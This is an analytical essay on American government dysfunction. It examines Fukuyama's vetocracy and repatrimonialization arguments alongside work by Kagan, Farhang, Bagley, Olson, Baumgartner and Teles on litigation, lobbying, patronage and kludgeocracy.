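In his 2013 essay for The American Interest, Fukuyama argued that courts and Congress had taken over work that belonged to the executive, that interest groups had distorted legislation, and that polarization had turned the constitutional checks into a vetocracy. He thought a parliamentary system would solve many of these problems, but he could barely imagine Americans adopting one. In 2014, he expected the decay to continue until some outside shock produced a coalition for reform.

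Fukuyama's emphasis had changed by February 2026, when he published *Why American Governments Can't Get Things Done* in the online magazine Persuasion. He now puts most of the blame on layers of procedure that have built up since the 1960s, and polarization plays no part in his explanation. In his account, left and right unwittingly helped each other. Conservatives wanted to restrain government, and progressives, suspicious of its ties to business, set up public interest law firms to sue it. He cites the legal scholar Nicholas Bagley's argument that many progressives believe correct procedure makes government legitimate. They want to cut carbon emissions, for example, but have helped create procedures that make it harder to build clean power plants and transmission lines.

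The public comment procedure created in 1946 shows how a modest check can grow. A major rule may now attract hundreds of thousands of comments, and people who think the agency answered them inadequately can sue. Fukuyama proposes "a culling of the veto points", a clear transfer of authority to the right parts of government, and new ways to hold them accountable.

This version is narrower than the one from 2013 and in some ways more useful. Many of the procedures he complains of come from statutes and regulations, so they could be removed without a new constitution. But repealing a statute still means getting a bill through Congress, past the obstacles that were central to his earlier argument. He also does not say which veto points should go or what the new forms of accountability would be. He offers the Apollo programme as proof that Americans have managed this before, but it shows that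 a government agency could once do remarkable things, not that a system with too many veto points can remove them.

Giving the president more power would be quicker, but Fukuyama warned in 2013 that adding executive powers to overcome legislative gridlock often creates as many problems as it solves. Latin American countries with presidential systems have repeatedly granted their presidents emergency powers to get around gridlock, and abuses have often followed. Speaking to Noema in 2025, Fukuyama connected the warning to President Trump's use of executive orders. He argued that people tire of rules that prevent government from building things or convicting criminals, and that some come to prefer a leader who ignores the rules. He thought that year's mass dismissals of civil servants were likely to end in disaster, and that the government should have freed its officials from excessive regulations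 instead. Even when a president bypasses Congress, agencies need competent staff and workable procedures to carry out the orders.

### If the voters are evenly split

Suppose half the voters want to reduce the deficit by raising taxes and the other half by cutting benefits. Each side's party controls one chamber of Congress, and no bill passes. City Journal's reviewer would see this as reasonable disagreement, with the checks giving government time to work through conflicting demands. It is not decay by Fukuyama's definition either, unless outdated ideas or entrenched insiders are causing the deadlock. He also accepts that majority rule is a practical compromise, since it can override nearly half the population. Requiring fewer people to agree makes decisions easier but leaves more people with little commitment to the result.

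Fukuyama replies that Americans are less divided than their politicians. He cites the political scientist Morris Fiorina's evidence that most people support moderate or compromise positions on many disputed issues, including abortion and the deficit, while party activists take more extreme ones. The people in the middle feel less strongly and do not organize. If that is right, a deadlocked Congress may reflect the views of activists rather than those of most voters. This could be true of some issues and not others, and surveys would have to ask about specific compromises, because a large majority for "reducing the deficit" could still split in half over how to do it.

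Even an evenly divided electorate does not justify every failure to act. Voters who disagree about taxes may still agree that the government should stay open while they argue, so a shutdown would not represent them even if a deadlock over taxes did. Some legislatures have what Fukuyama calls reversionary rules, which determine what happens when members cannot agree. A rule that automatically continued last year's budget would let Congress remain deadlocked over taxes without closing government offices.

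Deadlock usually favors the side that prefers the existing law, because that law stays in force. The advantage is greater if the law has drifted in that side's direction.

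## Courts and lawsuits as veto points

A court cannot block anything until somebody sues, so its power to obstruct depends on who may bring a case and what a judge can order. Anyone suing in a federal court needs standing, which roughly means a concrete injury that the court could put right. They also need a law that allows the suit. Some statutes contain a private right of action, which lets private people sue violators themselves instead of waiting for an agency to do it. The Administrative Procedure Act lets people harmed by an agency's decision ask a judge to review it, and the judge can set the decision aside.

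Fukuyama tends to group lawsuits that enforce government policy with lawsuits that try to block it. When a worker sues an employer for discrimination, the court enforces a policy that Congress has already made. When a carmaker sues over a new safety rule, the court may stop the government from acting. The court is a veto point only in the second case. The political scientist Sean Farhang draws the same distinction in *Litigation and Reform* (2011), between suits that go around the bureaucracy and suits that constrain it. The distinction is less clear when the alleged violator is itself a public body.

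### Dredging Oakland harbour

The port of Oakland, in California, began planning in the 1970s to dredge its harbour for new, larger container ships, and Congress authorized the work in 1986. The political scientist Robert Kagan made the project famous among critics of litigation. Thomas Burke and Jeb Barnes retell his account in an essay for the Niskanen Center, a think tank.

The port had trouble finding a place to put the mud. The Army Corps of Engineers planned to dump it in San Francisco Bay, but after people raised concerns, the port proposed a site along the coast. An environmental group sued, arguing for a more expensive site 50 miles out to sea. The port, the Corps and the Environmental Protection Agency settled with environmental and fishing groups on a plan that sent most of the mud to a site 10 miles out. Then a fishing group sued over the settlement. A federal court rejected that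 suit, but another group stopped the project in state court with a different legal argument. The port next chose the Sacramento–San Joaquin River Delta, and a local water agency sued. The water agency lost, but disposal costs had risen so much that the port halted the project itself.

In 1992 the port got permission for a plan that put some of the mud in San Francisco Bay, where the Corps had wanted it in the first place. It finished dredging in 1995. (Fukuyama dates the final plan to 1994 and puts the cost at many times the original estimates.)

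In *Adversarial Legalism*, Kagan (2001) uses the title phrase to mean making and enforcing policy through lawsuits between parties, and argues that Americans rely on this more than people in other rich countries do. He contrasts it with bureaucratic legalism, in which officials in a hierarchy apply the rules and a senior official can settle disputes. In much of Western Europe, representatives of business, labour and government negotiate a settlement and parliament ratifies it. The Oakland settlement, by contrast, bound only the groups that signed it. Fukuyama adds that voters can change a European ministry's rule at the next election, whereas American federal judges usually serve for life.

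No Oakland plaintiff held a veto in Tsebelis's sense, since the law did not require their agreement, but even those who lost caused delay. Kagan stresses that no proceeding ever definitively found the disposal plans dangerous. That is a fair criticism of the process, but it does not prove that every plan was safe. He also reports that agencies disagreed about which plans were lawful, so some of the delay would have occurred without any judges. Burke and Barnes think the underlying problem was that no agency or elected body had enough public trust to settle the matter. On their reading, the courts were filling that gap, and ending the lawsuits would not by itself create an authority that people accept.

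Oakland is also an extreme case, which is why people cite it. When opponents challenged a later dredging project there, Judge Wilken ruled for the defendants, including the Army Corps, in *Order Denying Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*.

### Why Congress chose lawsuits

Private parties filed about 97 per cent of the 1.6 million suits to enforce federal laws in the decade before Farhang's 2011 paper. He argues that Congress intended this. The liberals of the New Deal had trusted expert agencies, but by the late 1960s their successors thought that agencies were timid and had come to identify with the industries they regulated. Divided government also became more common. Different parties controlled Congress and the presidency for 21 per cent of the years from 1900 to 1968, and for 81 per cent of the rest of the century. Democrats in Congress were often writing laws for a Republican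 president's agencies to enforce, which gave them another reason for distrust. Private lawsuits allowed those laws to be enforced even if the president was unwilling to enforce them.

American litigants normally pay their own lawyers whether they win or lose, so a suit can cost a plaintiff more than it recovers. Congress therefore wrote exceptions that made losing defendants pay the plaintiff's fees, and sometimes double or triple damages. In *Litigation Reform*, Burbank and Farhang (2014) show that the number of such provisions and the rate of private suits both turned sharply upwards at the end of the 1960s. Much else changed in those years, so the timing is weak evidence that the provisions caused the suits. Congress provided a better test in 1991, when it increased what victims of job discrimination could recover. Farhang, in *Congressional Mobilization of Private Litigants*, found that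 this change increased litigation.

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which Congress strengthened in 1991, fits Farhang's explanation less neatly. Democrats held the presidency and both chambers in 1964, but they needed Republican votes to end a filibuster by southern senators. As Fukuyama recounts in The American Interest, Senate Republicans used this leverage to make private suits the main means of enforcement, in place of a powerful agency, so a veto in Congress helped produce the lawsuits.

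Fukuyama understates the number of private enforcement suits and overstates their growth. He writes that these cases grew "across the board" from fewer than a hundred a year in the late 1960s to more than 22,000 by the late 1990s. Burbank and Farhang count 3 private suits under federal statutes per 100,000 people in 1967 and 29 in 1996, or roughly 6,000 suits and 78,000. Fukuyama's number follows a passage on Title VII and is about right for job discrimination suits alone, which started near zero because Title VII took effect only in 1965. Private suits under all federal statutes still rose about tenfold per head, though scholars have not found a similar increase across American courts as a whole. None of these figures measures how often courts blocked the government, because most of the suits enforced the law against other parties.

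The case for private lawsuits is strongest where an agency is weak. In the late 1960s, civil rights groups saw that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had neither the money nor the political backing to do its job, while private plaintiffs were winning. Fukuyama accepts that litigation gave power to people whom government had excluded, beginning with African Americans. In his 2026 article, he also defends private suits in employment law, because often only the victims know that an employer has broken the law. He objects to them in environmental law, where impact assessments and other tools can reveal the damage.

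Fukuyama's complaint that enforcement through courts escapes democratic control is less well supported. *Legislating for Litigation*, a study of major regulatory laws from 1947 to 2008, found that Congress gave more than twice as much attention in hearings to the parts that relied heavily on lawsuits, and wrote them in about twice the detail. But this is evidence of control before a law passes, and Fukuyama worries mainly about what judges do with the law afterwards.

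The left is no longer alone in supporting private suits. In *A New (Republican) Litigation State?*, Burbank and Farhang (2021) studied bills introduced in Congress from 1989 to 2018. They conclude that Republicans still oppose private suits to enforce business regulation but now support them for causes such as gun rights and opposition to abortion.

### How a comment period became an obstacle

Agencies also face lawsuits over the rules they write. Under the public comment procedure of the 1946 Administrative Procedure Act, known as notice-and-comment rule-making, a final rule originally needed only a "concise general statement" of its basis and purpose.

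*The Procedure Fetish* (Nicholas Bagley, 2019) describes how judges made agency rulemaking much more demanding in the 1960s and 1970s. Judges expected agencies to disclose their evidence and answer every important comment. If the final rule departed too far from the proposal, the agency had to start again. In 1967 the Supreme Court let companies challenge a rule before anyone had enforced it against them. By 1978 the justices thought that lower courts had gone too far in inventing procedures, but most of the changes survived. Presidents and Congress added their own requirements, including a White House review of major rules and an analysis of how rules affect small businesses.

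An agency that learns late in the process that its rule needs a substantial change now has a reason not to make the change. It also cannot know which comments a judge will later consider important, so it answers as many as it can. Bagley cites research finding that about one in three challenges to agency action succeeds on some ground. Agencies therefore avoid or weaken rules that are likely to provoke a suit, so judges can influence even rules that nobody challenges in court. In *Regulation in a Litigious State*, published in The Regulatory Review, Kagan agrees that the expectation of lawsuits slows agencies but thinks it also protects public values.

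In *Does America Need a Deeper State to Save It?*, a 2026 UnPopulist debate with the economist Tyler Cowen, Fukuyama said that government punishes officials for breaking rules but does not promote them for getting results. Cowen accused him of picking the worst examples and pointed to the rapid development of Covid vaccines. Fukuyama replied that recent successes had gone around the normal rules. Pennsylvania's governor repaired a collapsed highway in about two weeks by suspending requirements that would have taken six months to a year. The repair shows how much time procedures can take, but procedures matter most when people object to a project, and few people object to reopening a road.

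Scholars dispute whether this has reduced the amount of regulation. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee counted federal rules over several decades and found that agencies were still issuing large numbers of them fairly quickly. Bagley answers that the worry is about economically important rules, and that an agency afraid of litigation may issue many weak rules instead of a few strong ones. Those are good reasons to distrust a simple count. He adds that a more complicated world should have produced more rules anyway. That may be true, but it would make almost any total consistent with the theory.

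### Bagley's doubts about procedure

Bagley wants active government, and his article mainly addresses liberals who want it too. He asks why they defend procedures when conservatives add more of them in order to obstruct agencies. He answers that lawyers believe procedure makes agencies legitimate and protects them from capture by private interests.

One argument for procedure is that it makes agencies legitimate. In the legal version of this argument, agencies combine powers that the Constitution separates, and careful procedure makes up for it. Bagley replies that Congress and the president created the agencies through ordinary legislation, and that if agencies really were unconstitutional, a comment period would not fix the problem. The other version is that procedure earns public respect. Bagley thinks people respect an agency that is capable, prompt and fair, and that procedure can help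 with fairness while making the agency slower and less capable. He does not claim that legally required procedures are useless, and he concedes that there is little good evidence about what most of them achieve. The lack of evidence weakens the case for keeping them all and the case for any particular cut equally.

Bagley's figures on regulatory capture suggest that courts favour organized interests, but less heavily than private meetings do. Financial firms and their representatives accounted for 93 per cent of the contacts that agencies had before issuing the Volcker Rule. Of the 106 court challenges to federal rules that Bagley collected from 2015 and 2016, regulated businesses or their trade associations brought 66, while public interest groups took part in 30. Abolishing these lawsuits might leave public interest groups with even less influence.

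Bagley's most important point for the theory of vetoes is that judges review action much more readily than inaction. An agency that adopts a rule must defend it, but one that decides not to enforce a rule usually owes a court no explanation. The rules on standing, which determine who can sue, add to the imbalance. A carmaker can cite the cost of a strict safety standard as an injury, but when a group representing drivers challenged a standard as too weak, a federal appeals court held that a small increase in risk was not a sufficient injury. Courts sometimes stop deregulation, as they did repeatedly when the first Trump administration suspended rules without following the required steps. Bagley still expects procedure to favour people who want less government, because an agency can neglect a rule without formally repealing it.

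In a response, *Progressive Textualism in Administrative Law*, Kovacs (2019) suggests returning to the text of the 1946 Act. Judges added many of the burdens themselves, so reading the Act literally could remove some of them without a new statute.

### The Supreme Court's recent changes

The Supreme Court has cut back private lawsuits, which Congress has rarely managed to do. Burbank and Farhang attribute this partly to the lack of vetoes inside the Court, where five justices can decide a case and none faces election. This lack of vetoes has also let the Court change the law on agencies quickly since 2024.

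In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended a 40-year-old doctrine under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges must now interpret such statutes themselves. This strengthens the courts' veto because an agency can lose even when its reading is reasonable, whether it is loosening or tightening rules. Three days later, in *Corner Post*, the Court ruled that the six-year limit for challenging a regulation starts when the regulation injures the plaintiff, so a new company can challenge an old rule. Tsebelis's theory implies that a gridlocked Congress will seldom amend a statute to overturn the judges' reading.

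Two Supreme Court rulings in 2025 weakened the veto. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, the Court told judges to defer to agencies about how much an environmental review must cover, which makes projects like Oakland's harder to stop. *Trump v. CASA* restricted nationwide injunctions, which had let a single district judge stop the government from applying a policy to anyone in the country. Judges must now generally limit such orders to what the plaintiffs need. Opponents can still bring a class action for everyone affected. The Court also left open whether judges may set aside an agency's rule nationwide under the 1946 Act, so the decision protects presidential orders more clearly than agency rules.

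In February 2026 the Court vetoed a presidential policy when it held that a 1977 emergency law did not authorize the tariffs Donald Trump had imposed under it. Presidents have done better in disputes over who controls the agencies. Bauer, Issacharoff and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy's Challenges*, write that Republican administrations have argued in court "with considerable success" for full presidential control, even over agencies that Congress made partly independent. Such control removes a possible veto within the executive branch, since presidents can fire commissioners who defy them, but companies and environmental groups can still sue. Agency experts must therefore satisfy both a president who can fire their superiors and judges who no longer defer to their reading of the law, which leaves them with less of the autonomy that Fukuyama wants to restore.

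## Interest groups and the return of patronage

Fukuyama wants officials to have autonomy partly because he fears that weakening the civil service leads to government by favours. The sociologist Max Weber called the traditional form of such government patrimonial rule, in which the ruler runs the state as an extension of his household and staffs it with relatives and friends. In *Rule of the Father*, Adams contrasts this with Weber's rational-legal bureaucracy, in which posts have defined duties, one qualified person can replace another, and officials keep private affairs separate from public ones.

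In a March 2025 essay, excerpted as *Francis Fukuyama on the Repatrimonialization of Our World*, Fukuyama writes that a patrimonial ruler could give a son or daughter a province as a wedding present. Nobody could call the gift corrupt until theorists such as Jean Bodin and Thomas Hobbes had distinguished the ruler's property from the state's.

Repatrimonialization is Fukuyama's term for the return of rule by favours in a state that had replaced it with impersonal rules. His examples include Tang China, the seventeenth-century Ottoman Empire and France before the Revolution, where the king sold the right to collect taxes. He thinks the danger never goes away, because people naturally favour their families and help those who have helped them. Entrance examinations and conflict-of-interest laws restrain these habits without removing them.

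### Favours that the law allows

American parties in the nineteenth century rewarded their supporters with government jobs, especially in post offices and customs houses. The Pendleton Act of 1883 began to replace this patronage with hiring on merit. In The American Interest in 2013, Fukuyama accepted that the old corruption had become rare in the federal government, but argued that influence could again be bought, this time legally.

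Fukuyama's argument depends on the difference between a bribe and a gift. American law defines bribery narrowly, as an explicit agreement to exchange one specific thing for another. A bank that gives money to a senator's campaign and asks for nothing breaks no law, but the senator may still feel obliged to the bank and help it a year later. Influence doesn't always require money, either. Fukuyama imagines a congressman at a conference on financial regulation, held at an expensive resort, who hears the banking industry's case and no serious argument against it. Veto points create more opportunities for such exchanges, because everyone who can stop a bill has something to offer in return.

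Fukuyama concluded in 2013 that the American state had been "thoroughly re-patrimonialized". This greatly stretches Weber's concept of patrimonialism, in which a ruler treats the state as part of his own household. Hundreds of legislators trading favours with thousands of organizations are not a household, and none of them owns the state. Most federal employees still got their jobs on merit. Fukuyama described something closer to capture, in which private interests steer public decisions towards their own ends.

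### Olson's theory of accumulating groups

Fukuyama's claim that interest groups build up over time draws on the economist Mancur Olson's *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982). Olson started from a problem of incentives. Suppose an import quota on sugar would give ten producers an extra $10 million each and cost 100 million consumers $1.50 each. Consumers would lose $150 million, more than the $100 million the producers would gain. Yet any one producer would profit from paying for a $2 million lobbying campaign alone, while no consumer would give up even an afternoon to oppose the quota and save $1.50.

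Small groups therefore organize more easily than large ones. A large group usually has to compel people to join or offer members something that outsiders cannot get, such as insurance or professional advice. Either approach takes leadership and luck, so few large groups organize quickly. Once formed, groups seldom disband. Olson inferred that stable countries gradually accumulate organizations that seek a larger share of existing wealth instead of producing more. The people who lose out are as hard to organize as the sugar consumers, so he expected that only a major shock, such as war or revolution, would remove these groups.

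The size of a group also affects how much harm it is willing to do. If its members earn 1 per cent of the national income, they bear roughly 1 per cent of any loss to the economy, so they can gain from a policy that costs the country almost 100 times what it brings them. If they earn half, they lose from any policy that costs the country more than twice what it brings them. Olson thought this was why the very large union federations of Scandinavia did less damage than many small unions would have done. On his theory, a country can have powerful interest groups without the decay that Fukuyama describes.

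Olson's best-known evidence was that West Germany and Japan, where defeat and occupation had destroyed many old organizations, grew quickly after 1945 while Britain grew slowly. The comparison is weak because West Germany and Japan were also rebuilding, and poorer countries can grow quickly by adopting methods that richer ones already use.

*Explaining the Rain* (Heckelman 2007) reviewed more than 50 studies of Olson's theory, including statistical comparisons and histories of single countries. Some of the tests favoured Olson. In 1983 Kwang Choi compared developed countries and found slower growth where institutions had gone longer without a major disruption. But years of stability are only a proxy for the number of interest groups. In 1988 Virginia Gray and David Lowery used data on interest groups in the American states and found little support for the theory. In 1997 Stephen Knack and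 Philip Keefer compared countries by membership in the kinds of organization that worried Olson, such as unions and professional associations, and did not find that higher membership went with slower growth.

Olson's account of which groups organize fits these results better than his account of national decline does. His claim about shocks also has an exception. In 1986, in peacetime and under divided government, Congress abolished many tax exemptions at once to pay for lower rates, even though organized groups had defended those exemptions for years. Congress later created many new ones, which is closer to what Olson would have expected.

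### What lobbyists get for their money

Fukuyama reports that the number of registered lobbying firms grew from 175 in 1971 to about 2,500 ten years later, and that in 2009 there were 13,700 registered lobbyists, spending more than $3.5 billion a year. The 2009 figure counts people rather than firms, so it cannot be compared directly with the earlier two, but the increase in the 1970s was plainly large.

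A newsletter from OpenSecrets, which tracks money in politics, put lobbying spending in 2025 at a record $5.08 billion (Archive of Political Emails, 2026). It counted 15,768 organizations that reported lobbying, up from 14,061 the year before. Bloomberg Government estimated the total at $5.3 billion. But consumer prices rose by about half between 2009 and 2025, so in real terms the industry was roughly the same size as in 2009, when Fukuyama's figures ended. Lobbying spending was also less than a tenth of 1 per cent of federal spending that year, so either influence costs very little or much of this money buys very little of it.

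In *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), the political scientist Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues tried to find out which. They chose 98 national policy issues at random so they wouldn't study only the famous fights. They interviewed more than 300 lobbyists, officials and congressional aides and went through 20,000 lobbying reports, according to Endeavors, a University of North Carolina magazine. They then followed each issue for four years to see who won.

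Lobbying campaigns failed to change policy in 60 per cent of cases. Resources explained less than 5 per cent of the difference between successful and unsuccessful efforts, according to Chicago Reference's summary of *Lobbying and Policy Change*. Businesses had more money, as the team had reported in *Does Money Buy Power* (2007), but rich organizations often faced other rich organizations, and each side of an issue usually included some groups with money and some without. Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues return to the same 98 issues in *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later* to ask whether the original winners are still winning.

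These findings support blockage more than capture. If the highest bidder could usually buy a new policy, money would have predicted the results much better. But 40 per cent of the campaigns did not fail, which is hard to describe as paralysis. A policy can also survive for reasons other than a veto, such as a lack of interest in Congress or a weak case for changing it.

The study is less informative about capture that had already happened. If the sugar producers won their quota in an earlier decade and consumers now try and fail to abolish it, the failure counts as a victory for the status quo, even though the producers lobbied to create that status quo. Business may therefore gain little from its latest campaign and still benefit greatly from existing law. Baumgartner's team and the Cato Institute's reviewer also both note that problems mainly affecting the poor hardly reached the congressional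 agenda. A sample of issues on which people are lobbying omits those that nobody has organized to raise.

### Madison, Tocqueville and the balance of groups

Pluralists, who see competition among groups as a normal part of democracy, would find much of this reassuring. James Madison argued in *Federalist* No. 10 that a large republic would contain too many factions for any one to dominate easily. Alexis de Tocqueville, who visited the United States in the 1830s, admired Americans' habit of forming associations, which taught people who were weak alone to act together and enabled them to resist a tyrannical government. Baumgartner's divided coalitions look rather like Madison's factions checking one another.

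Fukuyama takes this view seriously because he sees that "interest group" and "private association" are two names for the same thing. He rejects the idea of separating good groups, which pursue a cause, from bad ones, which pursue money. A charity that campaigns for research on one disease may draw funds away from a disease that is just as deadly and more common. A company that opposes a badly written rule may be protecting its workers as well as its profits, and its lobbyists may know things about the rule that legislators do not.

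His main answer is that the groups are unrepresentative. Poor and less educated people organize least, so a balance among existing groups leaves them out. He blames public sector unions as well as business, citing the unions as an obstacle to reforming government. He adds that bargaining between lobbyists treats people's interests as fixed, whereas people often change their minds when they discuss a question face to face with those who disagree.

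Madison worried mainly that one faction would take control of everything. The sugar quota is a different problem, because producers can win on sugar without influencing anything else, and a thousand such groups could each win in its own field without opposing one another. Pluralism works better when the people who would pay for a policy are organized too, as they often were in the disputes that Baumgartner's team followed. Neither side has shown which situation is more common across federal policy. Fukuyama's alternative of more deliberation needs officials or legislators who are free to act on what they learn, which is the autonomy he thinks they have lost.

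### Patronage under a strong president

Fukuyama sees patronage spreading from the top in the second Trump administration. His March 2025 essay cites the dismissal of inspectors general, who investigate misconduct inside agencies, and the refusal to enforce the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which bans bribing foreign officials. He also accuses the administration of favouring Elon Musk's businesses. The political scientists Stephen Hanson and Jeffrey Kopstein had revived Weber's term "patrimonialism" in their 2024 book *The Assault on the State*, and Jonathan Rauch applied it to Trump in *One word describes Trump* (The Atlantic, 2025). Kopstein later compared Trump's treatment of the state to running a family business in *Prof. Kopstein* (European Center for Populism Studies).

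Tariffs can create patronage, because a president who can impose them and then exempt particular companies gives companies a reason to seek his goodwill. In *Social Trust Has Really Eroded*, a July 2025 interview with Quillette's Matt Johnson, Fukuyama compared this to pleading with a king. He thought Trump also sincerely believed in tariffs, and that the expected turnout of people seeking favors had been somewhat disappointing.

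Lobbyists shifted their attention towards the executive branch. Bloomberg Government found that the largest increases in filings for 2025 involved the US Trade Representative, the vice president's office and the National Economic Council. Filings on trade rose by 42 per cent. The Washington Examiner's *The New Golden Age of lobbying* attributes much of the demand to arbitrary federal policy, which companies must watch closely to avoid tariffs or win subsidies. Frequent tariff changes would create some of this demand even under an honest president.

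The figures for individual firms are more suggestive of patronage. Ballard Partners, whose founder had chaired a committee that raised money for Trump, earned $88.1 million in 2025, which OpenSecrets put at 3.5 times its 2024 revenue. Checkmate Government Relations, whose head hunts with Donald Trump Jr., went from $70,000 in its first quarterly report, at the end of 2024, to $22.2 million in its first full year. The cryptocurrency exchange Binance hired Checkmate in September 2025 to lobby the White House on matters including "executive relief". A month later, Trump pardoned Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, who had pleaded guilty in a money-laundering case. This sequence does not prove that the lobbying secured the pardon, but clients might pay for personal connections to a president because he can grant pardons without anyone else's consent.

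In February 2026 the Office of Personnel Management also issued a final rule creating Schedule Policy/Career, a class of career posts whose holders lose most protections against dismissal. *Trump administration advances plan to strip job protections from career federal employees* (Federal News Network, 2026) gave an estimate of 50,000 affected employees and reported that about 94 per cent of public comments opposed the proposal. In June an order moved about 8,000 officials into the new class, according to *Trump’s edict making 8,000 feds at-will employees draws swift outcry* (Wagner, 2026). The administration has separately hired political appointees under another new category, Schedule G, according to *Trump quietly hired political appointees under a new job classification* (Newhouse, 2026).

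Officials at the personnel office deny that this is patronage. *Improving Performance, Accountability and Responsiveness in the Civil Service* (2026) justifies the rule on the grounds that supervisors find it very hard to remove employees, and OPM's guidance promises to hire and promote the affected staff on merit. Fukuyama agrees that dismissing a poor performer had become too difficult. But on a 2026 panel (transcript in The UnPopulist, 2026), he predicted that political appointees would replace tens of thousands of officials within a year or two, returning the country to the period before the Pendleton Act. He overstated the plan's reach when he said it would let the president dismiss everyone down to the local postmaster, since the rule covers posts that influence policy. Making an official easier to dismiss also doesn't necessarily mean giving the job to a supporter. Whether his prediction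 is right will depend on whom the administration hires to fill the vacancies.

Courts still restrain some of this. In October 2026 Judge Jesse Furman rejected the administration's argument that the law protecting civil servants usurps the president's constitutional power, as Wagner (2026) reported in *Judge*. The Supreme Court's tariff decision that February had already removed one way for the president to grant exemptions.

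### Two routes to the same result

Fukuyama's explanations from 2013 and 2025 are nearly opposite. In 2013 he blamed too much law and too many people with a say, and described legislators exploiting their ability to obstruct. In 2025 he told Johnson that populist leaders were using their election victories to wear down the legal limits on their power. In this later account, the president exploits his ability to act alone.

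*The Secular Decline of the American State* (Sitaraman, 2025) describes a captured government as the weak version of a patrimonial one, and argues that the American state had been deteriorating for decades before Trump. Both forms favour people with connections over people without them. But it is reasonable to treat them as two separate routes, because they need different remedies. Removing a committee's power to block bills would give lobbyists one fewer place to bargain, while removing a court's power to stop the president would make his favours more valuable.

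To an outsider, corruption under many vetoes should also look different from corruption under one powerful ruler. The economists Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny showed why in a 1993 article on corruption. Suppose 12 companies would seek an approval if it were free, and one drops out for each $1 million added to the price. A single corrupt official would make the most money by charging $6 million, and six companies would pay. If three officials must each consent and they set their prices separately, each will charge $3 million. The total rises to $9 million, only three companies pay, and the officials together collect less than the single official would. With many vetoes, corruption shows up as expensive delay. With one powerful ruler, business moves faster for those who can pay, and the number of corrupt deals may be higher.

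A strong president can also create vetoes beneath him. Fukuyama told the 2026 panel that a recent White House budget office directive required a political appointee to approve every federal grant, including grants for scientific research. The directive adds a veto point for researchers but not for the president. A count of all the vetoes in the system would not show who holds them or whom they bind, which is what matters for patronage.

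Either route can lead to the other. Fukuyama has argued that excessive procedure makes voters want a leader who ignores the rules. In pre-revolutionary France, patronage came first, when kings raised money by selling public offices, including judgeships that families could pass on to their heirs. The judges who owned these posts later used their courts to obstruct the crown's attempts to reform taxation.

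## Kludgeocracy: how vetoes produce complicated policy

People who can block a law often prefer to let it pass in exchange for changes. Teles built his theory of kludgeocracy on this habit. One kludge in a piece of software does little harm, but a program with hundreds of them is hard to understand and likely to crash, and Teles gives Windows as an example. In 2012 he thought American health care, education and taxation had reached this state. He also thought the size of American government had more or less settled, and that its complexity would become the bigger political question.

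### Paying the toll

Fukuyama's theory implies that many bills will fail, whereas Teles expects many of them to pass in a worse form, because people who can block a bill will usually let it through in exchange for something they want.

The least damaging concession to a legislator who can block a bill is a project for their district. It adds to the cost of the bill but leaves the policy intact, and Teles accepts that it may be money well spent. Protecting an existing programme does more damage. Suppose Congress wants to replace four small job-training programmes with one large one, and each of the four has a patron who can block the bill. If every patron lets the bill through in exchange for keeping their own programme, the country ends up with five programmes instead of one.

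Vetoes complicate policy in two other ways. A bill that needs the consent of many people with different aims is unlikely to follow a single logic. And because it is hard to get any bill past all the veto points, party leaders load as much as they can into one "omnibus" bill.

In the simplest version of Tsebelis's model, where policy varies along a single line, the four patrons would have blocked the reform because they had nothing to trade. Once they can trade, the bill may pass in a more complicated form instead. This fits Tsebelis's finding that countries with many veto players pass more minor laws and fewer significant ones, though he did not measure how complicated the laws were. Gridlock and kludges can also coexist, because an opposition party that gains from a bill's failure may refuse every concession, while a wavering member of the majority will usually support the bill in return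 for one.

Teles mentions the Affordable Care Act only in passing in his 2012 paper, but by late 2013 other commentators, including the economist Paul Krugman and the writer Michael Lind, were treating it as a perfect example of a kludge. Its drafters first planned one national exchange, a regulated market where people could buy insurance. They switched to a separate exchange for each state to get the bill through Congress, as the political scientist Jonathan Bernstein recounts in The American Prospect. Many Republican-led states then declined to run one, so the federal government had to run exchanges for them. The act also left employers' insurance, Medicare and Medicaid in place and built around them.

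Dodd-Frank similarly created a consumer protection bureau and a council of regulators but abolished only one existing agency. The Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission stayed separate although their work overlaps. Different congressional committees oversee them, and one committee would have lost its territory in a merger. The health law runs to 906 pages and Dodd-Frank to 849, according to the Cato Institute commentary, but length is a crude measure because a law that abolished old programmes could be just as long.

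Kludges do not always last. Congress or the courts later repealed or cut back several of the health law's most consequential provisions, some before they took effect (Scheffler 2024). Businesses and unions both opposed one of these, a tax on expensive employer health plans. In *The Struggle to Remake Politics*, Patashnik and Zelizer use the health law and Dodd-Frank to argue that political scientists have underestimated how fragile such reforms are. Teles's theory therefore fits programmes with organized beneficiaries better than it fits laws in general.

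### Hidden benefits and paid helpers

Another cause, Teles argues, is that Americans like the idea of small government but also want the government to deal with poverty, pensions and pollution. Politicians can satisfy both wishes by using tax breaks, regulations and private contracts to hide what the government does.

When Congress added prescription drugs to Medicare in 2003, Republicans insisted that private insurers run the new benefit. Teles says they hoped retired people would credit the insurers and not the government. In an earlier fight, conservatives who could not stop federal funding for schools had it split into many small programmes, which they thought would be easier to contain. Instead, each programme gained its own defenders, and the collection became almost impossible to streamline. Good Authority, a political science website, compares Teles's view to Terry Moe's argument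 that a law's enemies help to design it. These examples also involve bargaining, so the influence of public opinion is hard to separate from that of the vetoes.

The other cause is what Teles calls the "kludge industry". Limits on the number of federal employees push agencies to hire contractors and consultants, who regularly recommend more contracting and consulting. Knowledge of how a programme works moves from government to these firms, which have money to spend on keeping the work. Teles also blames think tanks for preferring clever schemes to simple ones. He shows that these groups profit from complexity, but not that they produce much of it.

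### Social Security and the 401(k)

The contrast Teles draws between two ways of providing for old age is the clearest illustration of what complexity does to a citizen.

Under Social Security, the public pension, employers deduct a tax from each pay packet and match it. The Social Security Administration records the worker's earnings, applies a formula to the 35 best-paid years, and pays a monthly pension that rises with prices. Retired people must apply and choose when to start, and waiting from 62 to 70 raises the monthly payment by about three quarters. Teles therefore exaggerates slightly when he says the cheques arrive without any effort by the recipient, but recipients never have to pick an investment.

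A 401(k), the usual workplace savings account, requires much more of workers, who have to decide how much to put in, which funds to buy, what to do with the account after changing jobs and how fast to spend it in retirement. People saving outside work use a different account, and those saving for a child's education use a third, the 529 plan. Each has its own limits and penalties.

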